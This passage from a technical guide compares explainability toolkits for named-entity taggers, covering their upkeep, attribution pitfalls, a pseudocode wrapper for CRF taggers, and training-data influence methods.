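| ELI5 | Model weights, black-box text explainer | Linear CRFs, other classifiers | Tutorial on when explanations fail | 2016–17 |
| CafGa | Scores for units the user chooses | Language models | Deletion and insertion curves | 2025 paper |

Of these nine, only Captum also has methods for finding influential training examples, and only ELI5 has a tutorial on CRFs. A developer with a neural CRF tagger therefore has to write some code whichever toolkit they choose.

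LIT and Ecco are visual tools for exploring a model. LIT comes from Google's PAIR group, and its L changed from "Language" to "Learning" in version 0.5, when the tool began to cover images and tables (PAIR, *Releases*). Ecco runs in notebooks and is labelled an alpha release of a research project. Sarti and colleagues count both among the few tools that support generative models, but warn that such tools often need extra code to work with Transformers.

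### Signs of upkeep

Captum looks well maintained, as Anaconda's *captum* page shows that the package was last updated on 17 April 2026. The current version needs Python 3.10 and PyTorch 2.3 or later. Captum's developers retired its visual interface, Captum Insights, after version 0.8.0, so older tutorials that rely on it are out of date.

Transformers Interpret is a riskier choice. Ecosyste.ms' *transformers-interpret*, an undated snapshot from a service that tracks open-source projects, shows 42 open issues and no code changes for over two years. The first version listed in Ecosyste.ms' *Recent Releases of transformers-interpret* is 0.10.0, which was almost three years old. The package requires Transformers 3.0.0 or later, with no upper limit, so it may install alongside versions its developer never tested. To check that it works, a user can run the documented NER example and compare the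 scores with those in the documentation.

Inseq falls between the two. Another undated snapshot shows that Sarti and colleagues had last changed its code about a year earlier, although they were closing new issues within a week on average. According to its documentation, a small team of graduate students maintains Inseq, and it is still in early development. It supports Python 3.10 to 3.12, so a developer who wants Captum, Inseq and Interpreto in one environment should choose a version in that range.

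### What the ready-made tagging explainer returns

The example in the Transformers Interpret documentation uses a BERT tagger trained on CoNLL-2003 and the sentence "We visited Paris last weekend, where Emmanuel Macron lives." For the tag B-LOC on "Paris", the word itself gets an attribution score of 0.909, "visited" gets 0.329, and no other token gets more than 0.152. One would expect the tagged word to score highest, and "visited" is a sensible clue for a place.

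The squares of the scores in this list add up to 1, so the library evidently rescales them. As a result, a user can't compare the sum of the scores, 1.71, with the change in the model's output. Rescaling also hides the strength of the evidence, because the squares add up to 1 whether the model preferred a tag to its closest rival by a little or a lot.

The example also skips all tokens tagged O to save computation. A user who wants to know why the model missed a name must turn this setting off, because the missed tokens are tagged O. The results are stored in a dictionary with each token's text as the key, so in "Manchester United beat Manchester City", the entry for the second "Manchester" would probably replace the entry for the first.

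For a CRF tagger, the bigger problem is the choice of target. The Transformers class for taggers outputs one set of logits per token, which a CRF would use as emission scores. Explaining only those logits leaves out the CRF's transition scores, which has the consequences described earlier.

### A wrapper for a CRF tagger

The remedy is a function that runs the encoder and the CRF and returns a single number. The one below returns the marginal log-odds of two tags. It uses only the forward algorithm, which every CRF uses in training to compute the normalising sum Z(x). To sum over the sequences that tag "Manchester" as ORG, it gives every other tag on that word a very large negative score, so sequences with those tags contribute nothing.

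```
function log_total(E, position, tag):
    F = copy of E
    F[position, every tag except tag] = -10000
    return forward_algorithm(F, transitions)   # log of summed exp(score)

function log_odds(vectors):
    E = emission_scores(vectors)               # encoder and output layer
    return log_total(E, 0, "B-ORG") - log_total(E, 0, "B-LOC")

x  = embed("Manchester United beat Arsenal in London")
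x0 = x with every word vector replaced by the mask vector

scores = integrated_gradients(log_odds, x, baseline=x0, steps=50)
gap    = sum(scores) - (log_odds(x) - log_odds(x0))
if |gap| > 0.05: repeat with more steps
```

Captum can report the gap as the "convergence delta" and has a setting for the number of steps. Captum's guidance is to raise that number if the gap is large. The model should be in evaluation mode, because some networks randomly switch off values during training and would otherwise give different scores on each run.

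A small gap shows only that the scores add up to the function's output, not that the output is correct, so the developer should also test the function on a case with a known answer. With the emission and transition scores of the two-word example, log_total gives 4.018 for ORG and 3.693 for LOC, so the function should return log-odds of 0.325. If it returns −1, it has left out the transitions. If it returns 1, it is comparing only the best sequence with each tag, or holding the tag of "United" fixed.

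The explanation can be checked on the same example, with the four emission scores as input and zeros as the baseline. "Manchester" should get −1.000 and "United" +1.325. With fifty steps, the gap is −0.006, well within the limit.

Mistakes in the numbering of tags are harder to notice. *Interpreto* describes a scenario in which a user debugs an emotion classifier. The highlighted words look plausible, but the predictions are wrong because different data sources number the classes differently. The same mistake can affect a tagger, because the caller usually selects a tag such as B-ORG by its number. A start marker added by the tokeniser can also shift every position by one, so the explanation is about the wrong word.

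For toolkits that expect a classifier with one logit per class, the wrapper can return log_total for every tag at the chosen position as the logits. Their softmax gives exactly the marginal probabilities, here 0.581 for ORG and 0.419 for LOC. However, Interpreto explains logits by default, and each log_total includes the scores of the whole sentence. A word that raised the totals of all the tags equally would get credit for ORG without changing its probability. Interpreto's option to explain the logarithm of the softmax avoids this.

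Removal methods can use the same idea with text as the input. The function takes several versions of the sentence and returns one number for each, and a library such as SHAP needs no access to the model's internals. The function must return a score rather than a label, because a removal that left the label unchanged would otherwise appear to have no effect. This requirement can be an obstacle with ready-made pipelines. In *Explainability for Spacy NER Models* (Andrew123), a spaCy user asks how to explain why the library's NER model chose a type such as PERSON. A respondent answers that spaCy has no native support for LIME or SHAP and suggests a separate project, alibi.

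### Reading a linear CRF with ELI5

Before neural encoders, many taggers were linear CRFs with hand-defined features, such as "the next word is 'United'". In these models, the emission score of a tag is the sum of the weights of the features present. The ELI5 tutorial trains such a tagger with the sklearn-crfsuite library and inspects its weights.

These invented weights produce the emission scores that "Manchester" has in the two-word example:

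| Feature at "Manchester" | ORG | LOC | ORG minus LOC |
|---|---|---|---|
| The word is "Manchester" | 0.2 | 1.6 | −1.4 |
| The first letter is a capital | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 |
| The next word is "United" | 0.4 | 0 | +0.4 |
| Total | 1.0 | 2.0 | −1.0 |

The capital letter has no effect on the choice between ORG and LOC. "United" has two effects, +0.4 through this feature and +1.325 through the transitions, which would be much harder to separate in a neural tagger. To contrast two complete tag sequences, the user can add up the feature weights and transition weights. This gives an exact result without gradients, altered sentences or sampling.

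A list of the model's largest weights doesn't explain a particular tag, however, because many of those features may be absent from the sentence. The user has to pick out the ones that are present. The weights also need careful interpretation, because a weight can be split in many ways between two features that nearly always occur together, with almost the same results. In a CRF, part of the preference for a tag can also be moved from the emission scores to the transition scores without changing any probability.

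The transition table is the one part of a neural CRF tagger that remains readable. With nine tags, it has only 81 numbers, plus those for the start and end of the sentence, so a developer can print it. A very high score for following one O tag with another may explain why the tagger misses names.

### Code for training examples

Captum contains several versions of TracIn, which compares gradients at saved stages of training. Ecosyste.ms' *Recent Releases of captum* reproduces the notes for version 0.8.0, which added two influence functions. One builds the full Hessian and the other, named after the Arnoldi iteration, finds its most important directions without building it. Both then keep only the k largest eigenvalues λᵢ of the Hessian and their eigenvectors vᵢ. For a training gradient g and a test gradient g′, the score is

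Σᵢ (g · vᵢ)(g′ · vᵢ) / λᵢ

With k at about 50, each example needs only about 50 stored numbers, and comparing two examples takes one short dot product. According to the notes, dropping small eigenvalues also helps numerical stability. But the formula divides by λᵢ, so the dropped terms can be the largest. If two gradients both have a component of 1 in directions with eigenvalues of 10 and 0.1, the terms are 0.1 and 10, and keeping only the first direction loses 99% of the score. Trying a different k would show whether the top training examples stay the same.

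The full-Hessian version is too slow for a whole transformer, but Captum can restrict it to some of the parameters. The output layer and transition table of Jain and colleagues' tagger have about 7,000 parameters, so their Hessian would have about 49 million entries and take up about 200 MB. A developer could therefore include the Hessian for at least these two parts, although Jain and colleagues left it out of their transformer experiments.

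Captum scores whole training examples, but a second wrapper can turn single tags into examples. Each item consists of a sentence, its annotated tags and one position t. For every possible tag j at that position, the wrapper returns

E(t, j) + A(yₜ₋₁, j) + A(j, yₜ₊₁)

The ordinary classification loss on these numbers is the conditional loss used in segment influence. When "United" is tagged ORG, the numbers for "Manchester" are 2 for ORG and 1 for LOC, which gives ORG the expected probability of 0.731. TracIn then compares one training annotation with one test tag. If the developer uses only the final version of the model and the same parameters as Jain and colleagues, the result is their simplified score, apart from a constant factor and possibly the sign.

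TracIn is easier to start with because it needs no Hessian. With Captum's influence functions, using the conditional loss for the training items could also change the Hessian, which should be computed from the loss the tagger was trained on. Kronfluence, dattri and Bergson are separate libraries that specialise in training-data attribution. Before choosing one for a tagger, a developer should check whether it accepts a custom loss for both training and test items.

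### Choosing the units of text

Most toolkits score tokens or words. Interpreto scores words by default and can also score tokens or whole sentences. CafGa lets users group any words into a unit, such as "Manchester United" or "beat Arsenal". Larger units also reduce computation. If a user divides a thirty-word sentence into eight units, exact Shapley values take only 256 runs of the model.

In a user study by Boyle and colleagues, participants found CafGa useful, especially those who work with language models. Participants also rated explanations made with it as more useful than those from two fully automatic methods. These ratings don't show that the explanations are faithful to the model, although CafGa also draws deletion and insertion curves, which test how the output responds to the chosen units. It is better to choose the units before seeing any scores, because users can otherwise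 keep regrouping the words until the explanation matches what they expected.

Captum has a related feature for prompts, in which the user writes a template with gaps and supplies both the actual contents and replacements. In the release notes' example, "Dave" from "Palm Coast" can become "Sarah" from "Seattle". The altered text remains fluent, unlike a sentence full of mask tokens. A developer could do the same in a CRF wrapper by replacing "United" with "Airport", although the scores would then measure the effect of "United" relative to "Airport".

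### DeformAr and patterns of errors

Explanations of single tags don't show whether an error is part of a pattern. *DeformAr* (Younes, 2025), a doctoral thesis, presents a debugging tool for finding such patterns in NER. The work began with a gap between an English BERT model, which had reached an F1 above 92.4, and the Arabic model AraBERT, which had reached only 84.2 despite being trained on more text (23 GB against 16 GB).

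DeformAr extracts data from the training set and the tagger and displays them in an interactive dashboard, which supports two kinds of analysis:

- Cross-component analysis compares properties of the dataset, such as how many words are missing from the training data, with the model's losses, confidence and errors, including errors in whole names.
- Behavioural analysis shows how the model represents individual tokens, how its attention changes with training, and which tokens behave unusually.

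A developer could use it to find out whether the names a tagger misses are mostly new words, words that the tokeniser splits into many pieces, or words that annotators labelled inconsistently. These causes need different fixes, and an attribution heatmap for a single name would not distinguish them.

These patterns are correlations, so if rare names often have many pieces, the dashboard can't show by itself whether the rarity or the number of pieces causes the errors. Its attention plots also have the weaknesses of attention described earlier. Younes designed the framework to work with any language, but applied it only to BERT taggers for Arabic and English.

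### From question to tool

Captum with the CRF wrapper is the best starting point for explaining a wrong entity type, such as LOC on "Manchester United". If the tagger has no CRF, the difference between the logits of the wrong and correct tags is enough, and Transformers Interpret can give a quick first impression. ELI5 can show the weights of a linear CRF directly. The user can test any of these explanations by replacing the highest-ranked context word and tagging the sentence again.

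Explaining why a tagger missed an entity requires comparing two tag sequences, one that marks the name as an entity and one that doesn't. A wrapper can return the difference between their scores, and the developer should report the transition scores separately. If a language model writes the entities as text, Inseq can compare its list with one that includes the missing name. Sarti and colleagues list *NoNE Found* (2024), a paper about explaining models that recognise no named entity, among the studies that used Inseq. If the tagger misses many names, an analysis like DeformAr's can help the developer decide which ones to examine first.

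A user who suspects an annotation error can start by sorting the training sentences by loss, which needs no special toolkit. To trace a particular wrong tag, they can then use TracIn in Captum with the wrapper for single tags. They can read the annotations with the strongest positive and negative influence, correct any that are wrong, and retrain the tagger to see whether the wrong tag disappears.

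Inseq can contrast a mistranslated word with the correct one. Sarti and colleagues offer the difference in logits as a target, which is safer than the difference in probabilities for the reason given earlier. The user should include the earlier output words in the attribution and start with the first wrong word, which means explaining "leraar" before "zijn" in the Dutch example.
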